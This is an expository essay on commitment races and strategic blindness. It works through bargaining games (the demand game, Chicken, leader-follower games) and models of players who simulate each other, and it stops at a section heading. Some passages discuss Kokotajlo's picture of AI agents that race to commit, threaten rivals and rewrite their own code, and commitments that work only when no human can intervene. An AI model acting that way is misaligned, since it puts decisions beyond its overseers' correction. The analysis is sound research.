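# Avoiding Knowledge of Rivals' Commitments in Commitment Races

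## Commitment races and why learning a rival's commitment can hurt

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so all of them commit earlier than is good for them collectively. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence, but the problem belongs to game theory and also arises among people, firms and states. One proposed defence is strategic blindness, which means deliberately not learning, simulating or thinking about what a rival has committed to. Simulating a rival means running or reasoning through its decision procedure to find out what it will do. Although knowing more usually helps, a two-player bargaining game is enough to illustrate the case for strategic blindness.

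### The demand game and Chicken

Two players, A and B, divide 100 units. Each claims a whole number of units. If the claims total 100 or less, each player receives what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose A claims 99 first, cannot take the claim back, and B sees it. B can claim 1 and receive 1, or claim more and receive nothing, so B claims 1. This is B's best response. A player's best response is the action that gives it the most, given what the other player does. A claimed 99 because it could foresee B's best response. The extra units A gets by going first are its first-mover advantage.

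Now suppose that B cannot see A's claim before making its own, and that A knows this. A's claim can no longer push B's claim down, so A has to guess what B will ask for. If A thinks B will claim either 50 or 1, claiming 99 has a higher expected payoff than claiming 50 only if A puts the chance of B claiming 1 above 50/99, or about 51%. So if A expects B to ask for half, A has reason to ask for half as well. An equal split is still not guaranteed, because if B expects A to claim 99, B's best response is 1. Claims of 99 and 1 therefore remain stable even when neither player can see the other's claim. B's ignorance only stops A from forcing that outcome by moving first.

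Chicken is a similar game with a heavier penalty for clashing. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, the swerver scores −1 and the other driver scores 1. If both swerve, each scores 0, and if they crash, each scores −10. The best response to a driver who is going straight is to swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can only go straight, so a rival who sees this will swerve. The gesture has no effect on a blindfolded rival. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

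A commitment is a binding choice of a later action, or of a rule for choosing it, that the agent cannot or will not revise. Throwing out the wheel and lodging an irrevocable claim are both commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, adds that a commitment is credible only when other actors believe that the committed party will follow through. A driver who throws out the wheel on a dark road, where the other driver cannot see it, is committed but does not influence the other driver.

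The phrase "or of a rule for choosing it" matters because commitments can be conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) contrasts earlier work in which a player rules out some of its own actions with work in which a player commits to an action that depends on what the others have committed to. Conditional commitments can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also distinguishes multilateral devices such as legal contracts, which need everyone's consent, from unilateral ones, which a single agent can use alone. The claim of 99 is unilateral and unconditional, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that this may be the most accessible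 kind of commitment, since an agent needs only some means of shaping its own incentives or options.

### Free information for one decision-maker, and for two

For a single decision-maker, free information never lowers expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization, meaning that when it learns a fact, it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that fact. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended Good's result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence.

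The proof, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out in full, is short. Let *h* stand for a state of the world that matters to the payoffs, *p* for something the agent might observe, and *a* for an act. Write *Cr(h ∩ p)* for the agent's prior probability that both *h* and *p* are true, and *a(h)* for what the act pays in state *h*. Good's theorem is then the inequality

$$\sum_{p}\max_{a}\sum_{h} Cr(h \cap p)\,a(h)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{p}\sum_{h} Cr(h \cap p)\,a(h)$$

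On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each observation. On the right, it picks one act for all of them. The left side is at least as large because an agent who looks can still do what it would have done without looking.

Suppose B faces a sealed envelope instead of a rival. Last week a machine printed a claim inside it, either 50 or 80 with equal probability. If B leaves the envelope shut, its best claim is 50, which succeeds half the time and so yields 25 on average. (The safe claim of 20 yields only 20.) If B opens the envelope, it can claim 50 against 50 and 20 against 80, which yields 35 on average, so B gains 10 units by looking. Now suppose A fills the envelope, knowing whether B will open it. If B will, A writes 99, and B gets 1.

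The inequality is still mathematically correct, but it no longer describes B's position. Both sides use the same probabilities for the claim in the envelope, whether or not B looks. Ahmed and Salow state the premise that making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of an available act depends, though it may change the agent's beliefs about those events. A's claim is such an event because it determines whether a claim of 50 by B succeeds. When A reacts to the prospect of B's looking, A becomes more likely to claim 99 and less likely to claim a moderate amount, so the premise is false.

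This can happen even if the rival does not watch B. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* states the condition that the probability of each possible answer must not depend on the choice to look, and gives a case where a prediction is enough to violate it. An agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first glance out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she foresaw a glance, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she foresaw no glance, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The weather has nothing to do with the money, yet an agent whom she predicts correctly leaves with $2 if it does not look and at most $1 if it does. The post also reaches a preference for not looking under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. An agent that is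 50% confident that she foresaw a glance expects $1 from not looking and taking the white box. It expects only $0.50 from looking, because looking will convince it that she foresaw the glance and lead it to take the black box.

The harm to B comes from what A expects before A commits. Once A has irrevocably claimed 99, nothing B does can change the claim, so Good's premise holds again, and B does better to look and take 1 unit than to claim 50 blindly and get nothing. B therefore wants A to expect that it will not look, but once A has committed, B has no reason not to look. A exploits B's adapting to the claim, not its looking. If B were known to look at a claim of 99 and claim 50 anyway, A would gain nothing by claiming 99. Looking leads to adapting only because Good's agent always takes the best act given what it has seen.

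All of this assumes a responsive rival, whose commitment depends on how it expects the other player to behave. A stubborn rival makes the same commitment whatever the other player does. Its commitment is like the claim in the envelope that the machine filled. The claim is already fixed, so Good's theorem applies in full, and refusing to look throws away useful information.

### Kokotajlo's argument

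If committing first is an advantage, both players will want to do it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this observation to warn about advanced AI, while noting that others had been thinking about the problem since 2009. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. These agents give no weight to history, including whether somebody maliciously arranged the bad options they face.

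A consequentialist will threaten anyone it thinks might give in and won't retaliate. It will also submit to a credible threat, because by then submitting has better consequences. In everyday life, concern for reputation limits both behaviors. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money, for example, because giving in would bring the bully back tomorrow. But Kokotajlo argues that this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough. He adds that repeated dealings don't guarantee protection, because the folk theorem of game theory shows that a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, can be stable when the same players meet again and again. So among consequentialists, whoever commits first can largely control what those who commit later do.

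"First" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. At any point on its own timeline, an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. In *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2018) had described a similar ordering, which he called logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in thought, sees that the move loses, and leaves the bishop alone. The player is logically later than the imagined game because the real move depends on it. Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition, not a formal definition. He observes that two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be logically later, which can be the wrong goal in Chicken.

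The demand game shows how the two orderings can differ. Suppose B must file its claim on Monday and A on Friday. A has long since settled on claiming 99 without considering B. On Sunday night B works out A's decision procedure, predicts the 99, and on Monday claims 1. B acted four days before A but still moved second in the sense that matters, because it chose its claim in response to A's. B was responding to A only because it had tried to understand A, so strategic blindness has to cover simulating and thinking about a rival as well as watching it.

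Commitment races arise because agents would do best as a group to learn about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, while the others can still learn of its commitment and adjust. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing pot or passing it on. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would rather stop just before the other does, so by backward reasoning the first player stops on the first turn. Agents in a commitment race likewise commit when they know least. Two agents who don't know about each other may commit to incompatible terms, for example because they differ slightly over what counts as a fair demand.

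Kokotajlo answers the objection that intelligent systems would surely see the disaster coming by arguing that they face pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to see it. He described the whole argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and offered no formal model. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the other side gives in. An agent gains nothing by committing early to a greedy demand against an opponent known not to yield, so the incentive to race depends on how strongly each agent believes that the others are consequentialists in his narrow sense.

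### Whether AI systems can commit more easily than people

Kokotajlo also argues that AI systems could make binding commitments more easily than people can. A person who swears lifelong vengeance on a whim cannot be sure of still meaning it next year, but an AI system could alter its own code to hold itself to a commitment. He expects their commitments to be easier to make credible too, particularly between agents that can predict each other in detail. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people and have less reason to worry about their reputation.

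Hammond and colleagues agree with part of this. They expect AI agents to serve as commitment devices, carrying out their owners' threats or promises under complicated conditions. They warn that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which would give people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. Their historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. They also cite theoretical work according to which the ability to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens whoever has it.

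However, rewriting one's code makes a commitment credible only if the rival can check the result. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and Hammond and colleagues report that schemes in which agents read each other's code had not found practical use by 2025. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the lack of credible commitment among agents built on language models, and describes contracts that such agents negotiate and execute themselves as largely unexplored. Kokotajlo's claim is plausible for systems that can inspect one another, but for the agents in use today it remains mostly a forecast.

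### Three ways to respond

A player who may face a rival's commitment has three broad options.

A **yielding agent** learns the rival's commitment and then does whatever is best for itself given that commitment. It takes whatever the rival leaves, so a responsive rival will leave it very little.

An agent that **stays blind** chooses its own claim without learning, simulating or thinking about its rival's. If the rival knows this before choosing its own commitment (visible blindness), it has reason to moderate its claim. A stubborn rival will not, however, and the two may clash.

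An agent with a **selective policy** looks at the rival's commitment but follows a rule, fixed in advance, for how often to yield to each possible commitment. For instance, it might always accept a claim of 50 but accept the remaining 1 unit only half the time when the rival claims 99. The rival would then get 49.5 on average from claiming 99, slightly less than from claiming 50.

The table gives B's average payoff in the demand game under each option. It assumes that a responsive rival knows B's approach before claiming, that a blind B claims 50, and that a selective B accepts a claim of 60 four times in five.

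| B's approach | Responsive rival | Stubborn rival claiming 60 | Stubborn rival claiming 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Stay blind | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective policy | 50 | 32 | 0.5 |

The selective policy looks strong in the table partly because the responsive rival reads B's rule correctly and B keeps to it after seeing the claim, and neither is easy to arrange. Whether yielding or blindness is better for B depends on how common stubborn rivals are and how much they claim. If they claim 99, blindness gives B the higher average as long as fewer than 98% of rivals are stubborn. If they claim 60, the threshold drops to about 55%, because by refusing to look B then gives up 40 units instead of 1 each time it meets a stubborn rival.

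## Game models of a bargainer who refuses to look

A blind B keeps half of the 100 units against a responsive A only if A knows that B will not look. The economist Thomas Schelling described this condition decades before anyone wrote about commitment races, and game theorists later proved it for the demand game. Their proof relies on an assumption about what two players claim when neither can see the other's claim.

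### Schelling on ignorance that the other side knows about

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. There, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that the two sides bargain by letter, so that an offer binds its writer on signing but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If a buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 for a house while the seller's commitment to $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale. Before signing, each side therefore has to consider whether the other has already signed.

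Schelling argued that a buyer who cannot receive mail may well have an advantage, since the seller's letter cannot deter a buyer it never reaches. The advantage depends on the seller knowing that the buyer is out of reach. Such a seller can see that only their own restraint will prevent a stalemate. A seller who does not know will sign for $19,000 as before.

Cutting off communication may also deter a threat, even if the motive is obvious. A racketeer, for example, cannot sell protection to someone he never finds at home. But the person has to cut off communication before the other side commits. As Schelling remarked, it does no good to be "out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat that already binds its sender.

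Schelling (1980) developed the point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If someone wrongly believes that his threat will get through, he makes it, fails to deter anyone and then has to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Soldiers facing a riot should therefore make it plain that no message is reaching them, by keeping their faces blank and catching nobody's eye. Schelling called it a paradox that genuine ignorance can help a player if the opponent recognizes it and takes it into account. He added that this never happens in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games the opponent has no shared disaster to avoid by holding back.

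Schelling also saw why this kind of ignorance is hard to keep up. A rational player cannot leave a letter unopened once it has arrived, because the sender will have acted on the assumption that the player would open it. No one can convincingly promise to forget something, either. Sometimes an outside party can solve the problem, such as the mediator Schelling described, who compares two offers and announces only whether they are compatible. If A and B both hand sealed claims to such a mediator, A knows that B has no opportunity to look at A's claim.

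*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) applies Schelling's remark to a bargainer who does not know what an offer is worth to the other side. Such a bargainer can still see the rival's claim and adapt to it, so evidence about ignorance of payoffs does not apply directly to strategic blindness.

### Four versions of the demand game

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) compares four versions of the demand game. Player A always claims before player B. The versions differ in whether B can refuse to look at A's claim, when B makes that choice, and whether A learns of it. Both players care only about their expected earnings, and each knows this about the other.

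| Version | When B chooses whether to look | Does A know B's choice? | What B should do | Claims by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible choice | Before A claims | Yes | Refuse to look | 50 and 50 |
| Hidden choice | Before A claims | No | Look | 99 and 1, or 100 and 0 |
| Late choice | After A claims | No | Look | 99 and 1, or 100 and 0 |
| No choice | B always sees the claim | Not applicable | Not applicable | 99 and 1, or 100 and 0 |

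An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Poulsen and Roos looked for equilibria that can also be found by reasoning backwards from the last move.

The version with no choice is the simplest. If A claims less than 100, B's best response is to claim exactly what is left. If A claims all 100, B gets nothing whatever it does, so any claim is a best response. A therefore claims 100 if B would respond to that by claiming 0, and 99 if B would respond with a positive claim. Either way, B gets at most 1 unit.

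If A can see whether B looks, a B that looks gets at most 1 unit. If B refuses to look, A knows that B will claim without knowing A's claim, so the game is equivalent to one of simultaneous claims, even though A still goes first. Poulsen and Roos assume that both players then claim 50, so B refuses to look. They note that B is in effect choosing between moving second with full information and moving at the same time as A.

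With a hidden choice, the argument turns on weak dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, whatever the other player does. Suppose A claims *a*, and compare a B that claims *x* without looking with a B that looks and takes the remainder:

$$
\text{look: } 100-a \qquad\qquad \text{blind: } \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 100-a\\ 0 & \text{if } x > 100-a \end{cases}
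$$

If B chooses its claim without seeing A's claim *a*, it never earns more than 100 − *a*, the amount it could get by looking. It earns less unless it happens to claim exactly 100 − *a* or A claims all 100 units. For example, a blind claim of 50 earns B 10 units less than looking would if A claims 40, and 40 units less if A claims 60. B therefore looks, and A, who can work this out, claims 99 or 100.

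The proof also covers a B that looks at its rival's claim and then refuses to settle for the remainder. That B earns nothing whenever it rejects a claim, while a B that yields earns something. Secretly planning to reject greedy claims therefore works no better than secretly refusing to look.

The proof is the same if B chooses after A has claimed. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier version of the same study, Poulsen (2007) explains that game theory treats the hidden and late versions as the same game because A cannot see B's choice in either. The timing of B's choice therefore gives A no reason to claim more or less. Schelling's traveler, who is out of town when the messenger arrives, is an example of the late version.

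### How firm the result about hidden blindness is

The hidden version has other equilibria. In one, A claims 50 and B claims 50 without looking. B loses nothing by not looking because A claims exactly 50, and A cannot do better because B will claim 50. Poulsen and Roos set this equilibrium aside because B's strategy is weakly dominated. If there is any chance that A claims something else, B does better to look. For example, if A claims 50 nine times in ten and 60 otherwise, B earns 45 on average by claiming 50 without looking and 49 by looking.

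For A to claim 99, it must also be fairly confident that B avoids dominated strategies. Suppose that a B who doesn't look would claim 50. A then prefers claiming 99 to claiming 50 only if it puts the chance that B looks, and so settles for 1, above 50/99. A single B can't change A's claim by secretly not looking, but A would prefer to claim 50 if it believed that most bargainers in B's position don't look. That belief would be hard to sustain, because each B would do at least as well by looking in private.

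The same arithmetic applies to a variant that Poulsen and Roos suggest but do not analyze. B publicly chooses a probability of looking, and A sees the probability but not whether B actually looked. They conjecture that B would choose zero. Zero is optimal on their assumptions, but it is not necessary. If B looks at most 50/99 of the time and claims 50 when it has not looked, A earns at least as much from claiming 50 as from claiming 99. B would keep its 50 units against a responsive rival, and up to about half the time it would see a stubborn rival's claim and could take the remainder.

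The visible version also assumes that B's choice is irrevocable. If B could reconsider after A had claimed, A would foresee this, and the game would become the late version, in which B looks. Poulsen deliberately left open how B binds itself. He treated the model as shorthand for situations where a commitment is easy to make and hard to renegotiate. The proof therefore shows what B gains from credible blindness, but not whether B can make its blindness credible.

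### When no split stands out

The weakest step in the proof is the assumption that both players claim 50 when B is visibly blind. When neither player can see the other's claim, all 101 pairs of whole-number claims that add up to 100 are equilibria, including 99 and 1. So is the pair in which both claim 100, since neither player can gain by changing its claim alone.

Poulsen and Roos choose 50:50 because it is the only equilibrium with equal earnings, apart from the one in which both claim everything and get nothing. They assume this makes it focal, Schelling's term for an outcome that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. The assumption fit their experiment, in which nearly nine in ten claims were exactly 50 when A knew that B had not looked. But the experiment's design helped an equal split stand out, because the players had no history, neither had contributed more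 than the other, and both earned money on the same scale.

Suppose instead that A supplied 70% of the money for a joint project and B supplied 30%. A may think the obvious division of the 100 units is in proportion to investment, while B thinks it is an equal split. If A can see that B won't look at A's claim, A claims 70, B claims 50, and both get nothing. If B had looked, it could have taken the remaining 30, though A might have claimed more if it had expected B to look.

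A reviewer of Poulsen and Roos's paper pointed out that their conclusion holds under a weaker assumption, which is that B expects some equilibrium that leaves it at least 1 unit. Since looking earns B at most 1, refusing to look is then at least as good. This is correct, but it still assumes that the two claims are compatible, and making them compatible is the main difficulty when there is no focal point.

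Equilibria in which the players randomize can illustrate the loss. Suppose each player claims either 60 or 40, and claims 60 one time in three. A claim of 40 always succeeds and earns 40. A claim of 60 succeeds only when the other player claims 40, which happens two times in three, so it also earns 40 on average. No other claim does better, so neither player has a reason to change. But they clash in one encounter out of nine, and in four out of nine both claim 40, leaving 20 units unclaimed.

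If the low claim is *l* and the high claim is 100 − *l*, each player makes the high claim with probability 1 − *l*/(100 − *l*) and earns *l* on average. The further apart the two claims are, the more often the players clash and the less each earns.

| Claims in use | How often each player makes the high claim | How often they clash | Average earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 only | Not applicable | 0% | 50 |
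| 40 and 60 | 33% | 11% | 40 |
| 25 and 75 | 67% | 44% | 25 |
| 10 and 90 | 89% | 79% | 10 |
| 1 and 99 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

In the last row, a visibly blind B does no better than a B that looks and yields. All of these are equilibria of the same game, so visible blindness can gain B 49 extra units or nothing, depending on what the players expect of each other.

Chicken has no equilibrium in which both drivers swerve, because each would rather go straight if the other is expected to swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who sees that the other has thrown out the wheel swerves and gets −1. A driver who is visibly blindfolded gets 1 if both expect the other driver to swerve, and −1 if both expect the blindfolded driver to swerve. In a third equilibrium, each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred encounters and each averages −0.1. The blindfolded driver does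 at least as well as the sighted one in all three equilibria, but if each driver expects the other to swerve, both go straight and get −10.

Conventions often decide which equilibrium people play, and they need not favor the party that refuses to look. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, discusses a game between rival claimants that has two unequal equilibria. Which one they play depends on whom they recognize as the owner. If both recognize A as the owner, B gains nothing by refusing to look, because B already knows what A will do.

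Schelling limited the advice to stop listening. He argued that when players are unsure which outcomes are efficient and must coordinate to reach one, a rational player cannot simply stop listening to escape pressure if that would make efficient cooperation impossible. In the demand game, a B that looks and yields never clashes with A, however uneven the split.

### A follower with imperfect sight

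The demand game has so many equilibria that it is hard to separate the effect of blindness from the effect of expectations. A game with only one equilibrium under simultaneous play avoids this problem. Huck and Müller (1998) used such a game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, with payoffs resembling those of two firms deciding how much to produce. The leader either expands or holds back, and the follower either gives way or stands firm. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

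| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the two move at the same time, the leader earns more by holding back whatever the follower does. The follower therefore stands firm, and the leader earns 3.20 and the follower 4.80. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader expands, because the follower's best response is then to give way. The leader earns 4.80 and the follower 2.40.

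A follower that visibly refuses to look therefore doubles its payoff, from 2.40 to 4.80, without needing a focal point. This makes the case for blindness stronger here than in the demand game. But if the leader does not know that the follower is blind, it expands, and a follower that stands firm gets 0.80, its worst payoff in the game.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a follower who looks but sometimes misreads the leader's move. He found that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage. Suppose the follower receives a report that is wrong one time in a hundred, and both players expect the leader to expand for certain. The follower will then treat any report of holding back as a mistake and give way anyway. The leader can therefore earn 6.40 by holding back, so it will not expand. The only equilibrium without randomization is the one from simultaneous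 play, in which the leader holds back and the follower stands firm, treating any report of expansion as a mistake.

In that equilibrium, a follower who sees the leader's move slightly unreliably gets 4.80 without refusing to look. Bagwell's result helps B much less in the demand game. According to Huck and Müller, Bagwell proved that the noisy game has exactly the same equilibria without randomization as the simultaneous game, provided the follower always has a single best response. Claims of 99 and 1 are an equilibrium of the simultaneous demand game, so noise does not remove A's favorite outcome.

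van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomized strategies. They showed that his game always has a randomized equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect sight when the noise is small. Huck and Müller worked out this equilibrium for their payoffs. Let *ε* be the probability that a report is wrong. The leader expands with probability 1 − *ε*. The follower always gives way after a report of expansion, and after a report of holding back it gives way with probability

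$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}$$

This works because the leader now holds back some of the time. A report of holding back is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower earns the same from either response. It can therefore give way just often enough to make the leader indifferent between expanding and holding back. When reports are wrong 1% of the time, the leader expands 99% of the time and averages 4.78, while the follower averages 2.41. When reports are wrong 10% of the time, the averages are 4.60 and 2.48, so the follower gains almost nothing from seeing badly in this equilibrium.

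Once reports are wrong more than a quarter of the time, the formula gives a negative probability and the equilibrium disappears. The leader then does best to hold back however the follower responds to the reports, and the follower gets 4.80. In this game, a follower can get that payoff without being completely blind, but its reports must be much less accurate than the slightly noisy ones Bagwell considered.

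The two results conflict only over which equilibrium the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of equilibrium selection to argue for their equilibrium, and Huck and Müller's experienced subjects came closer to it than to Bagwell's.

The leader's own mistakes also weaken the protection that noise gives a follower. Suppose a leader that means to expand accidentally holds back 2% of the time, and reports are wrong 1% of the time. A report of holding back is then true about two times in three, so the follower does best to believe the reports. Knowing this, the leader tries to expand and recovers its advantage without deliberately randomizing. Bagwell's equilibrium, in which the leader means to hold back, fails for the same reason, since a report of expansion would also be true about two times in three.

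With more than two players, the results are similar but less certain. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that some equilibria of the game with perfectly observed commitments may disappear when observation is slightly noisy. For almost all payoffs, however, play under noise can still come close to at least one of them. The exceptions involve special payoffs such as exact ties. The demand game has many ties, since every clash gives both players zero, so this result does not cover it.

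### A follower that has to pay to look

In a 2004 article, Felix Vardy studied leader-follower games in which the follower can observe the leader's move accurately, but at a cost. Morgan and Vardy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) later showed that in many standard games, even a small cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not observe the leader.

In the game above, suppose that looking reduces the follower's payoff by a small amount *k*. If the follower is sure that the leader will expand, it gives way without looking. The leader would then rather hold back and earn 6.40, so this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is sure that the leader will hold back, it stands firm, again without looking. This is the only equilibrium without randomization, and the follower gets 4.80 in it.

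Randomization again restores the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader holds back with probability *k*/1.6, where *k* is the cost of looking, and otherwise expands. The follower looks half the time and otherwise gives way without looking. If the leader expands, the follower gives way whether or not it looked, and the leader earns 4.80. If the leader holds back, it earns 3.20 when the follower looks and 6.40 when it does not, which also averages 4.80. Either way, the leader keeps the full value of moving first. When *k* is 0.08, the leader holds back 5% of the time, and the follower averages 2.44 after subtracting the cost of looking.

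Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found the same type of equilibrium in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal of the leader's move. Randomization again fully preserves the value of commitment. A small cost of looking, like slight noise, therefore protects the follower in one equilibrium but not in another.

A large cost is more dependable. In the numerical game, looking is worth most to the follower when the leader is equally likely to expand or hold back. The follower then expects 3.60 if it looks and 2.80 if it does not, so looking is never worth more than 0.80. If looking costs more than that and the leader knows it, the leader can infer that the follower will not look, and the follower gets 4.80. The follower does not have to promise anything or resist a temptation to look. A follower that can publicly make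 looking costly enough can therefore obtain the credible blindness that Poulsen and Roos assume.

If looking reduces B's payoff, the result also changes for the demand game in which A cannot tell whether B has looked. The proof that B should look relied on looking being free. Suppose instead that looking reduces B's payoff by 1 unit, perhaps because B must spend computing time running A's program. If A claims 50, B gets 50 units by claiming 50 blind, but only 49 by looking first. Looking no longer weakly dominates staying blind, so the equal split remains a reasonable equilibrium. However, A claiming 99 and B claiming 1 is also still an equilibrium, because a B that expects A to claim 99 will claim 1 without giving up a unit to confirm it.

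## Game models of agents that can simulate each other

Anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it does, so predicting an AI agent may take little more than computing time. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) modeled games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. This is like a follower paying to see a leader's move, but their model covers any two-player game. They found that the option to simulate can help both players, help only one, or hurt both.

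### The cost of simulating and the value of knowing

In this model, player B in any two-player game gets one extra action, simulating player A, which reduces B's payoff by *c*. The simulation reveals exactly what A is about to do, including the result of any random draw A uses to decide. B then plays its best response. A cannot tell whether B has simulated it, or at least cannot react to being simulated. B can simulate always, never or some of the time.

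How much a simulation is worth to B depends on how uncertain B is about A. Let *P(a)* be the probability that A takes action *a*, and *u(b, a)* what B earns from action *b* in that case. The value of information is

$$V=\sum_{a}P(a)\max_{b}u(b,a)\;-\;\max_{b}\sum_{a}P(a)\,u(b,a)$$

*V* is the gap between the two sides of Good's inequality, so it is never negative. In the example of the sealed envelope filled by a machine, *V* was the 10 units B gained by looking. If B is already certain what A will do, *V* is zero. For any given behavior by A, simulating earns B exactly *V* − *c* more than the best it can do without simulating. In an equilibrium where B simulates only some of the time, *V* must therefore equal *c*.

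If someone subsidizes simulation, so that *c* is negative, B does best to simulate whatever A does. A can therefore count on B simulating, which makes A the first mover. In the demand game, A then claims 99 or 100.

If *c* exceeds the difference between B's highest possible payoff in the game and the payoff B can guarantee itself, B never simulates, and the equilibria are those of the original game.

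For costs in between, an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when *c* is at least *V*, given how A behaves in that equilibrium. If A does not randomize, *V* is zero and the equilibrium survives at any nonnegative cost. This is true of both the 50:50 split and the claims of 99 and 1 in the demand game. By contrast, in the equilibrium where each player claims 60 one time in three and 40 otherwise, a B that could see each claim would average 53.3 instead of 40, so *V* is 13.3. If *c* is lower than that, this wasteful equilibrium disappears. A low simulation cost therefore eliminates some of the clashes that make visible blindness harmful, but it does not determine whether the split is equal or lopsided.

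### The Commitment Game

Kovařík and colleagues use a small example, the Commitment Game, to show that the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. B chooses a row and A chooses a column. Each cell lists B's payoff first, then A's.

| | A plays Left | A plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| B plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| B plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B simulates | 2 − *c*, 1 | 1 − *c*, 2 |

Without the last row, A does better with Left whatever B does, so B plays Down. This is the only equilibrium, in which B gets 2 and A gets 1.

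If B is sure to simulate, only the last row matters to A. A then gets 1 from Left and 2 from Right, because B will answer Right with Up. So A plays Right, and B's payoff falls from 2 to 1, even if simulating is free and perfectly accurate.

However, Down and Left remain an equilibrium for any *c* of zero or more. If B expects Left, it earns 2 from Down and 2 − *c* from simulating. If A expects Down, it earns 1 from Left and nothing from Right. So the option to simulate does not hurt B unless A expects B to use it often enough. The equilibria at three values of *c* are as follows.

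| Cost of simulating | B's behavior | A's behavior | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (a subsidy) | Always simulates | Right | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Down | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Simulates half the time, otherwise Up | Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Simulates half the time, otherwise Down | Left 90% of the time | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | Down | Left | 2 | 1 |

If simulating subtracts more than two thirds of a unit from the simulator's payoff, only Down and Left remain. If it subtracts less, B's loss depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

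When simulation is free, the original equilibrium is fragile, because simulating never does worse for B than Down and does better if A plays Right by mistake. Poulsen and Roos ruled out hidden blindness in the demand game for the same reason. A positive cost makes the equilibrium more robust. If *c* is 0.1, for example, B prefers Down to simulating as long as it thinks A is less than 10% likely to play Right.

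B can also visibly give up the ability to simulate. Left is then A's best action whatever B does, so B gets 2 without relying on a focal point, like the follower in Huck and Müller's game.

In games with several equilibria, a subsidy for simulating leaves only the one that favors A, which Kovařík and colleagues note could be bad, neutral or good for B, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. It can be good for B in Battle of the Sexes, where two partners want to go out together but prefer different events. Suppose each earns 2 at its own favorite, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they go separately. In the randomized equilibrium they often miss each other, and each earns two thirds on average. With subsidized simulation, B follows A to A's favorite and earns 1 plus the subsidy.

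They also describe Chicken as a game whose randomized equilibrium is worse for both players than either of the other equilibria, but that is not true with the payoffs used earlier. A driver averages −0.1 in the randomized equilibrium and gets −1 when the other driver is sure to go straight. So apart from the subsidy, a driver who always simulates can only lose or break even.

### Games in which simulation helps both players, or hurts both

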